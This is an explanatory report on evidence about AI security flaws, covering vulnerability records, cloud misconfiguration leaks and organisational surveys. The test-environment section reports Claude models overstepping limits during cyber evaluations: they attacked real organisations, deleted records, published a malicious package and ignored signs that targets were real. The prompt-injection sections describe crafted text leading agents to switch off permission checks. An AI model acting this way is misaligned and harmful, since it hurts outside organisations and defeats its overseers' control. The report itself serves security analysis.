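New search tools also raise the number of recorded vulnerabilities, though the register may still contain only a small part of what searchers find. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes a program that sends inference servers many overlapping requests and checks for crashes, delays and corrupted answers. In early tests on two popular servers, vLLM and SGLang, it found 15 vulnerabilities. The servers' developers confirmed 10 of them, but only two had CVE numbers.

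The organisations that assign CVE numbers can also affect the totals. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page of a public vulnerability database, credits the security company VulnCheck with 6,106 CVE records in the 180 days to mid-October 2026. The equivalent page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, showed 10,299 by early December. Most of these records presumably have nothing to do with AI. An increase this large in seven weeks probably reflects VulnCheck's workload more than any change in software quality.

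The number of AI-related vulnerability records with high or critical scores grew from 20 in 2020 to 641 in 2025. This growth may partly reflect who is searching, because people who search for a reward look for severe flaws. In Trend's reward programme, 23% of the 35 AI-related cases were critical, compared with 11% of all scored AI-related records.

The series is good evidence that AI software has many known flaws for its owners to patch, but it only weakly supports the claim that the software is getting less safe. To show a decline in safety, someone would have to search the same products for flaws with the same effort every year.

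### Which mistakes recur

Girnus and colleagues had weakness types for only 664 of their 6,086 records. The most common was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a script in another user's browser, with 62 records. Code injection had 45 and unsafe deserialisation had 38. In the 295 GitHub advisories, code injection was the most common with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each.

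Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models. This is partly due to their method, since whoever files an advisory picks a weakness type from the existing list. But when two of the researchers read 100 of the advisories and classified them by OWASP's risks for language-model applications, they assigned 44 to supply-chain risks, 20 to excessive agency and 18 to prompt injection. Of the 100 advisories, 37 fitted more than one category.

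Studies of older machine-learning software give different results. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) found that denial of service, improper input validation and buffer overflows were most common across 854 code repositories. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) had reported similar results, also from 854 repositories. The two studies share authors and probably a sample, so they should count as one piece of evidence. TensorFlow and the image library OpenCV were among the worst affected. Such libraries manage memory directly for speed, which may explain the overflows.

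Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, counted how many vulnerabilities in AI software involve a language model. They collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components from Huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Five researchers traced how an attacker would exploit each one. Only 41 required a language model to do something, such as write code that the software then ran.

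The 41 vulnerabilities make up 35% of the 116 that the team judged to be connected with language models. They make up 1.4% of the total, which supports the view that most reported AI flaws are ordinary software flaws, but that total includes 2,772 vulnerabilities that the team judged to have no connection with language models.

| Study | Sample | Leading weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Girnus and colleagues | 664 AI-related CVE records, 2018–2025 | Cross-site scripting, code injection, unsafe deserialisation |
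| Shifat and colleagues | 295 GitHub advisories, January 2025 to January 2026 | Code injection, command injection, unsafe deserialisation |
| Foundjem and colleagues | 854 machine-learning repositories | Denial of service, improper input validation, buffer overflow |
| Ma and colleagues | 41 vulnerabilities that need a language model | Code injection and other injection flaws (66%) |

### Model files that run code

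Python programs often save models in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. Loading the file carries out the steps, so a program that loads a stranger's model may run the stranger's code.

Ma and colleagues give the example of CVE-2024-11394, a flaw in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. A crafted model file could run an attacker's code as soon as the library loaded it. More recently, Girnus and colleagues noted deserialisation flaws scoring 9.8 in HunyuanVideo and HunyuanDiT, two models from the Chinese company Tencent.

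The best fix is a format that can store only numbers and their labels, because such a file contains no instructions to run. For models already saved as pickle files, *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a safer way to load them.

Neither remedy helps with models that need their own code to work. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) found that these make up only 2–4% of the models on Hugging Face and two similar sites, but that is still about 45,000 repositories with code that runs when the model loads. The study also scanned this code for flaws with automated tools. More than 95% of one tool's alerts concerned the same fault, comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the danger.

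The same mistake can affect messages as well as files. Inference servers often divide their work among several processes, which send each other data. Oligo Security found servers from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, as well as vLLM and SGLang, that unpacked these messages with pickle. Programmers had copied the unsafe code from project to project, sometimes line for line. The Hacker News (2025) traces the code to CVE-2024-50050, a flaw in Meta's software for its Llama models, and gives two severity scores for that flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

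Copying code makes repairs harder to spread, because when Meta corrects its own code, the copies elsewhere don't change. A tool that lists the libraries a product uses would probably miss these copies, since copied code doesn't appear on the list. Copying also distorts vulnerability counts, because one programmer's mistake can end up as several CVE records.

### Files with a false length

The Ollama flaw, CVE-2026-7482, involves a model format called GGUF. A GGUF file contains large blocks of numbers and lists where each block starts and how long it is. Ollama relied on the listed length, so if it was longer than the actual data, the software kept reading into whatever was next in the server's memory and copied it into a new model file. According to MITRE's record, the copied data could include API keys, the developer's instructions to a model and other users' conversations.

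Version 0.17.1 of Ollama compares a file's stated length with its real length before reading it. Every file either passes or fails this check.

The record lists one weakness, an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), but according to its description, the functions an attacker would use also require no login. Someone counting weakness types would record a memory error and miss the lack of authentication, which made the error much more dangerous.

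*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security company that discovered the flaw, claims that Ollama accepts requests from every network by default. The CVE record contradicts this claim, although it is more accurate for Docker users. The default matters because the score of 9.1 is based on the assumption that an attacker can reach the server over a network. Cyera also estimates that about 300,000 servers are exposed, far more than internet scans have found.

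### Media that a server fetches and opens

Many models now accept pictures and video, so their servers have to decode complicated files from strangers. CVE-2026-22778, in vLLM, combines two faults in this process. One is that when somebody sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message, which contained an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at random positions in memory so that attackers can't predict where anything is. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leak reduced the number of possible positions from four billion to about eight.

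The other fault was in a decoder for JPEG 2000 images, which could write past the end of its allotted memory. An attacker who knew roughly how the memory was laid out could use this to run code on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) gives the two faults combined a score of 9.8 and notes that an attacker can deliver the harmful file by submitting the web address of a video, which the server then fetches itself. A filter that inspected only the request would miss the file, because the request contains just an ordinary link.

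vLLM's developers fixed the problem in version 0.14.1. More generally, a server can send strangers a plain error message and keep the details in a private log, and its owner can update the decoders. The second step is easy to forget, because the decoder belongs to a different project from the server.

Fetching an address can be dangerous even if the server never opens a harmful file. A server inside the hospital's network can reach machines that outsiders can't, such as the one that stores patients' records. If it fetches any address it receives, an outsider can use it to send requests to those machines. This attack is called server-side request forgery. Ma and colleagues cite a case in LiteLLM, the gateway program that holds keys for several AI providers. The usual remedy is to let the server fetch only from a list of permitted addresses.

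Some server flaws occur even when every request is well-formed. In the tests of vLLM and SGLang, requests that arrived together could silently corrupt one another's answers because the server reuses stored work to save time. In the hospital, one patient's message might affect another's rank. Input validation would accept both messages, so the developers have to fix how the server keeps requests separate.

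### Why prompt injection has no equivalent repair

A program can check a file by comparing its stated length with its real length, because the two match in every safe file. There is no similar rule for separating instructions from data in a prompt. The developer's directions and the patient's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. Developers can mark where the patient's text begins, but the model has only learned from examples to treat the text after the marker differently, and it doesn't always do so.

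Databases once had a similar problem. Programs built a command by inserting the user's text into it, so a user who typed part of a command could change its meaning. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. This solution doesn't work for a language model, which has to interpret a patient's message to do its task.

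MITRE's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, still recommends validating input, mainly to remove special markup and to guard against ordinary attacks on any tools the model can use.

CVE-2026-96893 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software development. Under certain conditions, it let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and make the agent run commands that appeared to come from someone else. GitLab staff found the flaw, which had a severity score of 7.3, and the company released fixed versions in October 2026. Developers can fix a specific flaw like this one, but they can't block the text that an agent is supposed to read, which can also carry an attacker's instructions.

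How easily a model follows planted instructions depends partly on its training. Amazon's record of a flaw in Kiro Web, its online coding service, applies to agents running "specific models", including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The same software may have been safe with other models. But a more resistant model only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can usually try again with different wording.

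### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Developers put ordinary software between the model and dangerous actions. Two vulnerability records from 2026 show how this protection can fail. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools asked a person for permission before running code, but a crafted prompt could get the model to turn off the permission request through another tool. MoviePilot, a media program, had a list of forbidden commands, but text on a web page could instruct the model to mark a dangerous command as already confirmed. In both cases, the model could change a setting meant to restrain it. Developers can fix this flaw completely by keeping the setting where the model can't access it.

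Ma and colleagues measured how well current AI tools repair flaws that involve a language model. They tested five coding agents with four models each, or 20 combinations. The agents' first-attempt success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for other types of vulnerabilities. In at least one category of flaw, 16 of the 20 combinations repaired nothing. The hardest categories were database queries written by a model, actions taken by an agent and the display of a model's output on a page.

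On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. For example, a patch that stopped a code-running agent from running any code would make it safe but fail the tests of normal function. The tests replayed fixed examples of hostile model output instead of attacking a live model, so they measured whether the surrounding software stays safe when a model produces such output, not how often an attack can make it do so.

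In 20 of the team's 41 cases, the software ran code or expressions that a model had written. One was a tool in LangChain, a popular library for building AI applications, that had a model write out a sum and then ran what it wrote. A calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs would do the same job. It would check the model's output, for which there is often a reliable rule, instead of the input, for which there is none.

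The hospital could do the same by accepting only "urgent", "soon" or "routine" from its sorter. A planted instruction could then no longer delete a file or reveal a password, but it could still move a message to the top of the queue by making the sorter answer "urgent".

### What the register misses

Few records cite CWE-1427. GCVE's page listed 19 in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL's page listed 32 in early December. At least one of the 32 probably cites it by mistake. That record describes a fault in how IBM i, an operating system, calls a library, and it involves no language model.

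The real number of prompt-injection flaws is almost certainly higher than the register shows. Shifat and colleagues drew their 100 advisories from 260 on packages with a known or possible link to language models, and 18 of the 100 involved prompt injection. At that rate, the 260 would include about 47, or roughly 30 to 60 allowing for the size of the sample. That is more than the whole register showed in October 2026, even though the advisories came from a single site in little over a year.

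The gap exists partly because people often file a flaw under its final effect. If a planted instruction leads to a harmful command, the label "command injection" is correct but leaves out the model's part in the attack. MITRE's guidance adds to the gap by suggesting that a different entry may be needed when the planted text comes from a third-party source, such as a web page.

Flaws in hosted services rarely enter the register. *Position*, the paper on disclosing AI vulnerabilities, points out that CVE and CWE were designed around publicly available software, which outsiders can inspect. When a provider repairs its own service, customers have nothing to install, and reporting is voluntary. Kiro Web is an exception, since Amazon published a record even though it told customers they didn't need to act.

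Faults in data fit CVE records even less well, because a CVE record lists the affected versions of a product and a poisoned label has no version number. Companies also keep models and training data secret, so an outsider often can't reproduce a fault. *Position* proposes demonstrating the same underlying fault on an independent public model. This would protect trade secrets, but it requires correctly identifying the cause, which *Position* describes as hard and sometimes impossible.

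Girnus and colleagues also suspect that Western databases miss many flaws in Chinese products. Tencent accounted for eight of the 35 AI-related cases in Trend's reward programme.

Existing vulnerability records now get less scrutiny. NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to aim to analyse every CVE record, adding severity scores and lists of affected products. It analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has analysed only records that meet certain criteria and labelled the rest "lowest priority". It still prioritises vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on 15 April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's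 *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

NIST has also stopped routinely scoring vulnerabilities that already have a score from the organisation that assigned the CVE number. NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, last modified in June, lists only Echo's weakness type for the Ollama flaw and only Echo's score under the newest version of CVSS. Without a second analyst, errors like the label on the IBM record are more likely to go uncorrected.

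The change could also distort future research. Ma and colleagues found vulnerabilities partly by searching the database's lists of affected products, which NIST's analysts used to fill in. If those lists stay empty, the same search will find fewer AI vulnerabilities in 2027, even if developers report more.

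## Case reports of misconfigured cloud services

A customer's open storage folder seldom gets a CVE record, so most public knowledge of such mistakes comes from case reports. Typically, a researcher finds exposed data, tells the owner and publishes a report once the owner has secured the data.

### How providers and customers divide the work

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and ready-made services. It looks after the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers' data separate, while the customer decides what to store and who may use it. Who does the remaining work depends on the service. If a hospital rents a virtual machine (a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one), it has to update the operating system and the inference server itself. If it rents a managed AI service, the provider does that work, but the hospital still chooses which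 staff can use the model and which folders the model can read.

Only the provider can repair a fault in its storage software that lets one customer read another's files. But if a hospital marks its own folder as public, the software is working as designed, and the provider can't tell that the hospital did so by mistake.

Responsibility for default settings is harder to assign, because the provider chooses them and the customer accepts them, often without noticing. *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?*, published by Tenable, a company that sells security tools, compares cloud services to the stacking game Jenga, because providers build one service on top of another and the upper one inherits risky settings from the lower. Tenable gives the example of a managed notebook, a service in which developers write and run code, which may sit on a container service that runs on a virtual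 machine. If the virtual machine gives its users full administrative rights by default, the notebook may do the same, and the customer won't see this in the notebook's own settings.

The same few mistakes recur in the published cases. Somebody makes a storage folder public, leaves a database without a password, or shares a link that gives access to more than intended. A service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person, has more permissions than the program needs. An app lets each user read every other user's data, or a test network that should be isolated has a path to the internet.

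### Microsoft's access link

In 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading them from Azure, the company's cloud. The link contained a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token, a signed string that gives anyone who holds it access to chosen files for a chosen period. According to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered the mistake, this token gave access to the whole storage account and allowed "full control", including deleting and overwriting files. The token was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day somebody extended it to 2051.

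Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) reported that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk. Wiz had found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, so the claim that no other service was at risk depends on Microsoft's own investigation.

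Wiz found the link in June 2023 while searching the internet for misconfigured storage. Microsoft regularly rescans its public code for secrets, and its scanner had already flagged the link, but the company had wrongly marked the alert as a false alarm.

Neither company reports that anyone else used the link, but this is weak evidence that nobody did. The link had been public for nearly three years. Wiz explains that Azure keeps detailed logs of token use only if the owner turns them on for each storage account, and that its default summary figures go back only 93 days.

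Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it. It also extended its scanning to cover any token with excessive rights or an expiry date too far in the future.

The two companies disagree about how much the product was to blame. Microsoft found "no security issue or vulnerability within Azure Storage or the SAS token feature". Wiz objects that this kind of token is created on the user's own machine, so Azure has no record of it and the storage account still looks private to an administrator. To cancel such a token, an administrator has to replace the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. Microsoft advises customers to let tokens expire within an hour, but its software accepted one lasting thirty years. Both companies have a point, since Microsoft's researchers made the mistake and the product made it easy to make and hard to notice.

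### From a leak to a tampered model

The instructions on GitHub were to download a model file through the link and load it with a script. Anyone who had the link could have replaced that file with another of the same name. The files used a format based on pickle, so readers who followed the instructions would have run an attacker's code on their own machines. Even with a safer format, the attacker could have substituted a model with a backdoor.

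A leak can therefore become an integrity problem only if it includes permission to write. A read-only link to the same account would have exposed the same messages, but would not have let anyone change the models. This link did allow writing, but Wiz describes only what an attacker could have done, and neither company reports an altered file.

Tampering also requires a different fix. Revoking a link stops further copying, but a tampered model stays in the folder and on the computers of everyone who downloaded it. The owner has to compare each file with a copy or hash made before the exposure. Neither account describes such a check.

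Training data in open storage raises the same problem. An intruder who could write to the hospital's training folder could supply labels, not just the messages that a patient with a portal account can send. Tenable (2025) examined customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for using ready-made models, and found that 14% had at least one bucket (storage folder) of training data without an explicit block on public access. It also found that 5% of customers had at least one bucket it classed as overly permissive. A bucket without an explicit block may still be private, and a public one may still be read-only, so these figures are upper limits on how many customers had training data that a stranger could change. They don't show that anyone changed it.

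### DeepSeek's database

In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It ran on ClickHouse, a program for analysing large volumes of data such as logs.

The database contained more than a million log entries from 6 January onwards. They included users' chats, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems, all in plain text. A visitor could type database commands into a web page and had full control over the data. Depending on the settings, such commands might also have retrieved other files from the server.

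Wiz investigated DeepSeek because the company had suddenly become famous. Its app had just reached first place in Apple's App Store (Nolan, 2025, *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*). The researchers listed about 30 of the company's internet addresses, most of which looked harmless, then tried less common ports and found the database within minutes.

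Wiz reports no evidence that anyone else had accessed the database, but its team found the exposure within minutes, so others could have found it too. The researchers say they ran no commands more intrusive than listing the database's contents, so they did not test whether they could change the data. Changing it would have falsified DeepSeek's logs, but could have affected a model only if DeepSeek used those logs for training, which Wiz doesn't suggest it did.

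DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. A full repair would also mean replacing every key in the logs.

The length of an exposure can matter as much as the size of the database. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, published by Today's General Counsel, describes a similar lapse at Vyro AI, a maker of image and chatbot apps. Its database stored only several days of logs, but search engines had indexed it as early as February, months before researchers reported it. Anyone who returned every few days could have collected far more than the researchers saw. The logs included access tokens that an attacker could have used to take over users' accounts.

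### 302.ai's storage

302.ai is an intermediary that gives its customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that a storage bucket the company kept on Azure was open to the public. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), Cybernews couldn't be certain how the bucket came to be exposed but thought it was probably an accident.

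The bucket held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Images, videos and audio made up about 98% of that volume. The bucket also held more than 26,000 archives of conversations and attached files, and more than 144,000 chat logs. The chat logs were less than 1% of the files, but some contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, so the total size of a leak is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

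Some of the chats came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The manufacturer used 302.ai, which stored the conversations on Microsoft's cloud and passed requests to another company's model. Few of the customers are likely to have heard of 302.ai. Nothing in the case suggests a breach at Microsoft or at the companies that made the models.

Cybernews researchers found the bucket and saw no evidence that criminals had accessed or downloaded the files. The data went offline after the researchers contacted 302.ai.

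Cybernews also found a public storage bucket on Google's cloud belonging to WotNot, which builds chatbots for other businesses. It contained 346,381 files, including passports and medical records. TechRadar's *AI chatbot builder leaks hundreds of thousands of records online* reports that the bucket stayed public for more than two months after the first warning.

### An app that didn't separate its users

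Storage can require a login and still be open to almost anyone. Codeway's app Chat & Ask AI kept its users' conversations on Firebase, a Google platform that stores data for mobile apps. The developer has to write rules that determine which data each user can read. 404 Media explains that Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user. Because the app had authentication but lacked authorisation, any such user could read everybody's chats.

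An independent researcher known as Harry found the flaw and said he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) adds that data from Codeway's other apps was also exposed. Codeway reportedly fixed the rules in all its apps within hours of Harry's report on 20 January 2026.

Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* points out that it is difficult to determine whether anyone else had copied the data by then. Harry extracted about a million messages to analyse, which went well beyond what Wiz says it did at DeepSeek. The people who wrote the messages might consider that misuse.

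### Test environments connected to the internet

A wrong setting at Anthropic let the company's models get into other people's systems, whereas the earlier cases exposed a company's data to outsiders.

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can attack computers by giving them "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built and hosted some of the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the hidden text.

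In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic counts four incidents, involving seven runs of the exercises:

- The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
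- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
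- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic wrote in July that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and endpoints that required no login. In one case they got in through a debugging page that displayed credentials. So a misconfiguration in the test environment led the models to others on the open internet.

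Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test. It reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents within two days. Anthropic could initially reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this search missed a fourth incident, which came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

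The evidence of harm is much stronger here than in the storage cases. Anthropic had recorded what its models did, so it could reconstruct each intrusion step by step, but the owner of an open folder may have no record of who accessed it.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It has since added monitoring and set requirements that outside testing companies must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped. Such a check can be as simple as trying to open an outside website from the test machine, but each company seems to have relied on the other's understanding of the network.

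Both the misconfiguration and the models' behavior contributed to the incidents. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that their targets were real. But it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

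Two similar incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability, so a correctly configured network might not have contained them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

### Measurements of customers' settings

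Security companies that monitor their customers' cloud accounts can count wrong settings without waiting for a leak. Tenable's 2025 report used two years of data from systems in active use on the three largest clouds, Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's. Its next report, summarised in *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (Tenable, 2026), used AI data up to December 2025, according to *Tenable warns AI adoption is outpacing governance as cloud exposure risks surge* (Doyle, 2026).

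Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) has the largest sample, with hundreds of thousands of cloud environments observed during 2025. Wiz treats its figures as lower limits, and it now belongs to Google, one of the three big cloud providers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The newest data comes from Orca, another security company. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) describes results from more than 1,200 organisations on Orca's platform in the second quarter of 2026.

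| Report | Who was counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tenable, 2025 | Organisations using Google's Vertex AI notebooks | 77% had at least one notebook with an over-privileged default service account |
| Tenable, 2025 | Users of SageMaker, Amazon's service for building models | 91% had at least one notebook with full administrative rights |
| Tenable, 2026 | Organisations that Tenable observed | 18% had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could take on |
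| *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* | Cloud environments with MCP servers | 5% had at least one such server facing the internet |
| Woo, 2026 | Orca's customers that use SageMaker | 80% kept all five insecure defaults |

The highest percentages concern defaults. The five defaults Orca lists are full administrative rights, direct internet access, an older and less safe way of giving a machine its credentials, no customer-owned private network, and no customer-controlled encryption key. Since four in five customers leave all five unchanged, the provider's choice of defaults probably explains more than any one customer's carelessness. Safer defaults could protect most of these customers at once.

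Counting organisations with "at least one" bad setting also produces high figures. If each notebook independently has a 10% chance of being set up badly, an organisation with 20 notebooks has an 88% chance of being counted (1 − 0.9^20). The percentage of organisations counted can therefore rise simply because they use more notebooks.

The settings also differ in how much they expose. Administrative rights on a notebook help only an intruder who already has access. Orca reports that between 87% and 98% of AI workloads lack customer-managed encryption, but their stored data is usually still encrypted because the large providers normally encrypt it with their own keys. An internet-facing MCP server is closer to the open endpoints that scans count. Wiz found MCP servers in 80% of environments, and 5% of those had one exposed to the internet, or about 4% of all the environments it observed.

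Unused access is another problem that outsiders can't see. Tenable found that 73% of SageMaker roles and 70% of Bedrock agent roles were inactive. A role is a set of permissions that a program can take on, and an intruder can still use an inactive one. Deleting inactive roles should cause the owner little disruption.

All of these organisations had connected their accounts to a security product. They may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the product because they knew they had problems, so the reports could understate or overstate how common bad settings are. None of the reports shows how many of the bad settings led to a leak.

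### Faults that customers cannot repair

Customers can change an unsafe default setting or replace a link that grants too much access, but they cannot fix a provider's failure to isolate customers from one another or its mishandling of the data they send. Reports on AI platforms seldom establish which kind of fault occurred, because an exposed prompt looks the same from outside whether the provider's software, staff or policy caused the exposure.

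A test with planted secrets by HD Moore, who works for the security company Dragos, caught one such provider. Dragos sent nearly two million requests between July and November 2026, and the secrets included private web links. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that when requests went through the cloud of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, somebody or something repeatedly opened the links two to three days later, even where the user had opted out of data storage. One link turned up weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a workplace chat service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it.

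MiniMax said its security system had opened the links automatically to check them for threats. It said it had stopped this, deleted the addresses and found no evidence that full conversations leaked. Automatic checks could explain visits that followed a regular pattern, but not the link in the chat channel or later attempts to download private code that the prompts had mentioned. MiniMax did not comment on either. It is still unclear whether the cause was a setting, a policy or an intruder.

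A hospital with perfect settings would have been just as exposed, and could have protected itself only by keeping secrets out of its prompts or choosing another provider. Atlas Cloud, a US company that had passed requests to MiniMax, stopped doing so and told users of three MiniMax models to treat any secrets they had sent as compromised. Across the providers tested, strangers also used some of the planted credentials for Amazon's cloud, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

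### Breaches that nobody reports

The MiniMax links came to light only because Dragos had planted them. Leaks of this kind can leave customers with no sign that anything is wrong, and customers who don't notice a leak can't report it. The organisations that Claude entered did not notice the intrusions, and Anthropic's first search missed one that was by then about six months old.

The published cases also reflect where researchers look. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it was in the news. A small company with a similar open database might have gone unnoticed for years, or might have closed it after a private warning that neither side made public.

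The number of published cases can't be turned into a rate, because case reports rarely give the number of companies checked. Ten leaks among 50 companies would be a much higher rate than ten among 5,000. Harry's follow-up is an exception. He tested 200 iPhone apps for the flaw he had found in Chat & Ask AI, and 103 had it, but this result applies only to the apps he chose and to one type of mistake.

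It is also unclear whether AI companies are worse at configuring cloud services than other companies. Tenable examined cloud systems in general from October 2024 to March 2025 and also reported sensitive data exposed through avoidable misconfigurations. DeepSeek and Chat & Ask AI had both attracted huge numbers of users, and fast growth could lead to hasty configuration in any industry. To separate the effect of AI from that of growth, researchers would have to check AI companies and other companies of similar age and size for the same mistakes, using the same method.

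## Surveys of organisations and their security policies

A company that would never publish an account of a breach may still admit to one in an anonymous survey. But the answers depend on who takes part and how they understand the questions, and both have varied widely across surveys of AI security.

### Early interviews and surveys

For the Microsoft study *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Most of the organisations were large, 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and none were start-ups. They were shown a list of 11 attacks and asked which one would affect them most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, followed by model stealing (copying a model by querying it) with six. Nobody chose attacks on the supply chain or on software dependencies.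 The published votes add up to 29, but each organisation had only one vote, so at least one count is wrong.

The question was about impact, so an organisation could choose poisoning without thinking it likely. The team suspected people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up abusive language from Twitter users within a day. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning.

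Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked practitioners about their experience of attacks as well as their fears. They recruited 139 unpaid participants through personal contacts and online communities, and asked whether anyone had ever "circumvented" their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five of them described attacks on machine learning. Two of those five reported errors by self-driving vehicles, and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Of the others, six described data breaches, four described other attacks such as theft of computing power, and nine gave answers too vague to classify.

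The other three included two cases of poisoning. In one, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The hospital's contractor could do the same, and this is one of very few reports of labellers doing so.

Before naming any attacks, the team asked practitioners about their most pressing security challenges. They mentioned ordinary security problems 35 times and attacks specific to machine learning 21 times, and seven of those 21 mentions were of poisoning. Later in the questionnaire, the team included an invented attack, in which training data deletes the finished model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks on average, but some still rated it highly, apparently because it was on the list.

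Newer academic surveys are scarce. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni message board. Concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. However, the team ran six tests for such associations, and neither of the two involving security would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The larger survey by Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about these attacks were more worried about them, so rankings of fears may partly reflect which respondents have had training on the attacks.

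### IBM's breach figures

The most quoted recent numbers come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. IBM sells security products and sponsors the yearly study, which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts. For the 2025 report, Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations in 16 countries and regions. All 600 organisations had suffered a data breach of some kind between March 2024 and February 2025.

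Of the 600 breached organisations surveyed, 78 (13%) reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach. About 76 of those 78 (97%) lacked proper access controls for AI, which is under 13% of the full sample. Because the survey covered only breached organisations, neither percentage applies to companies in general.

The 97% also lacks a comparison. If nearly all the other organisations had no access controls either, the figure would say nothing about what caused the breaches. The next edition makes a rough comparison possible. IBM (2026) studied 602 breached organisations between March 2025 and February 2026, and the legal blog Alston Privacy gives the share with AI incidents as 21%, or about 126 organisations. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, while 40% of all the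 organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 10 of the 126 had controls, compared with about 231 of the other 476:

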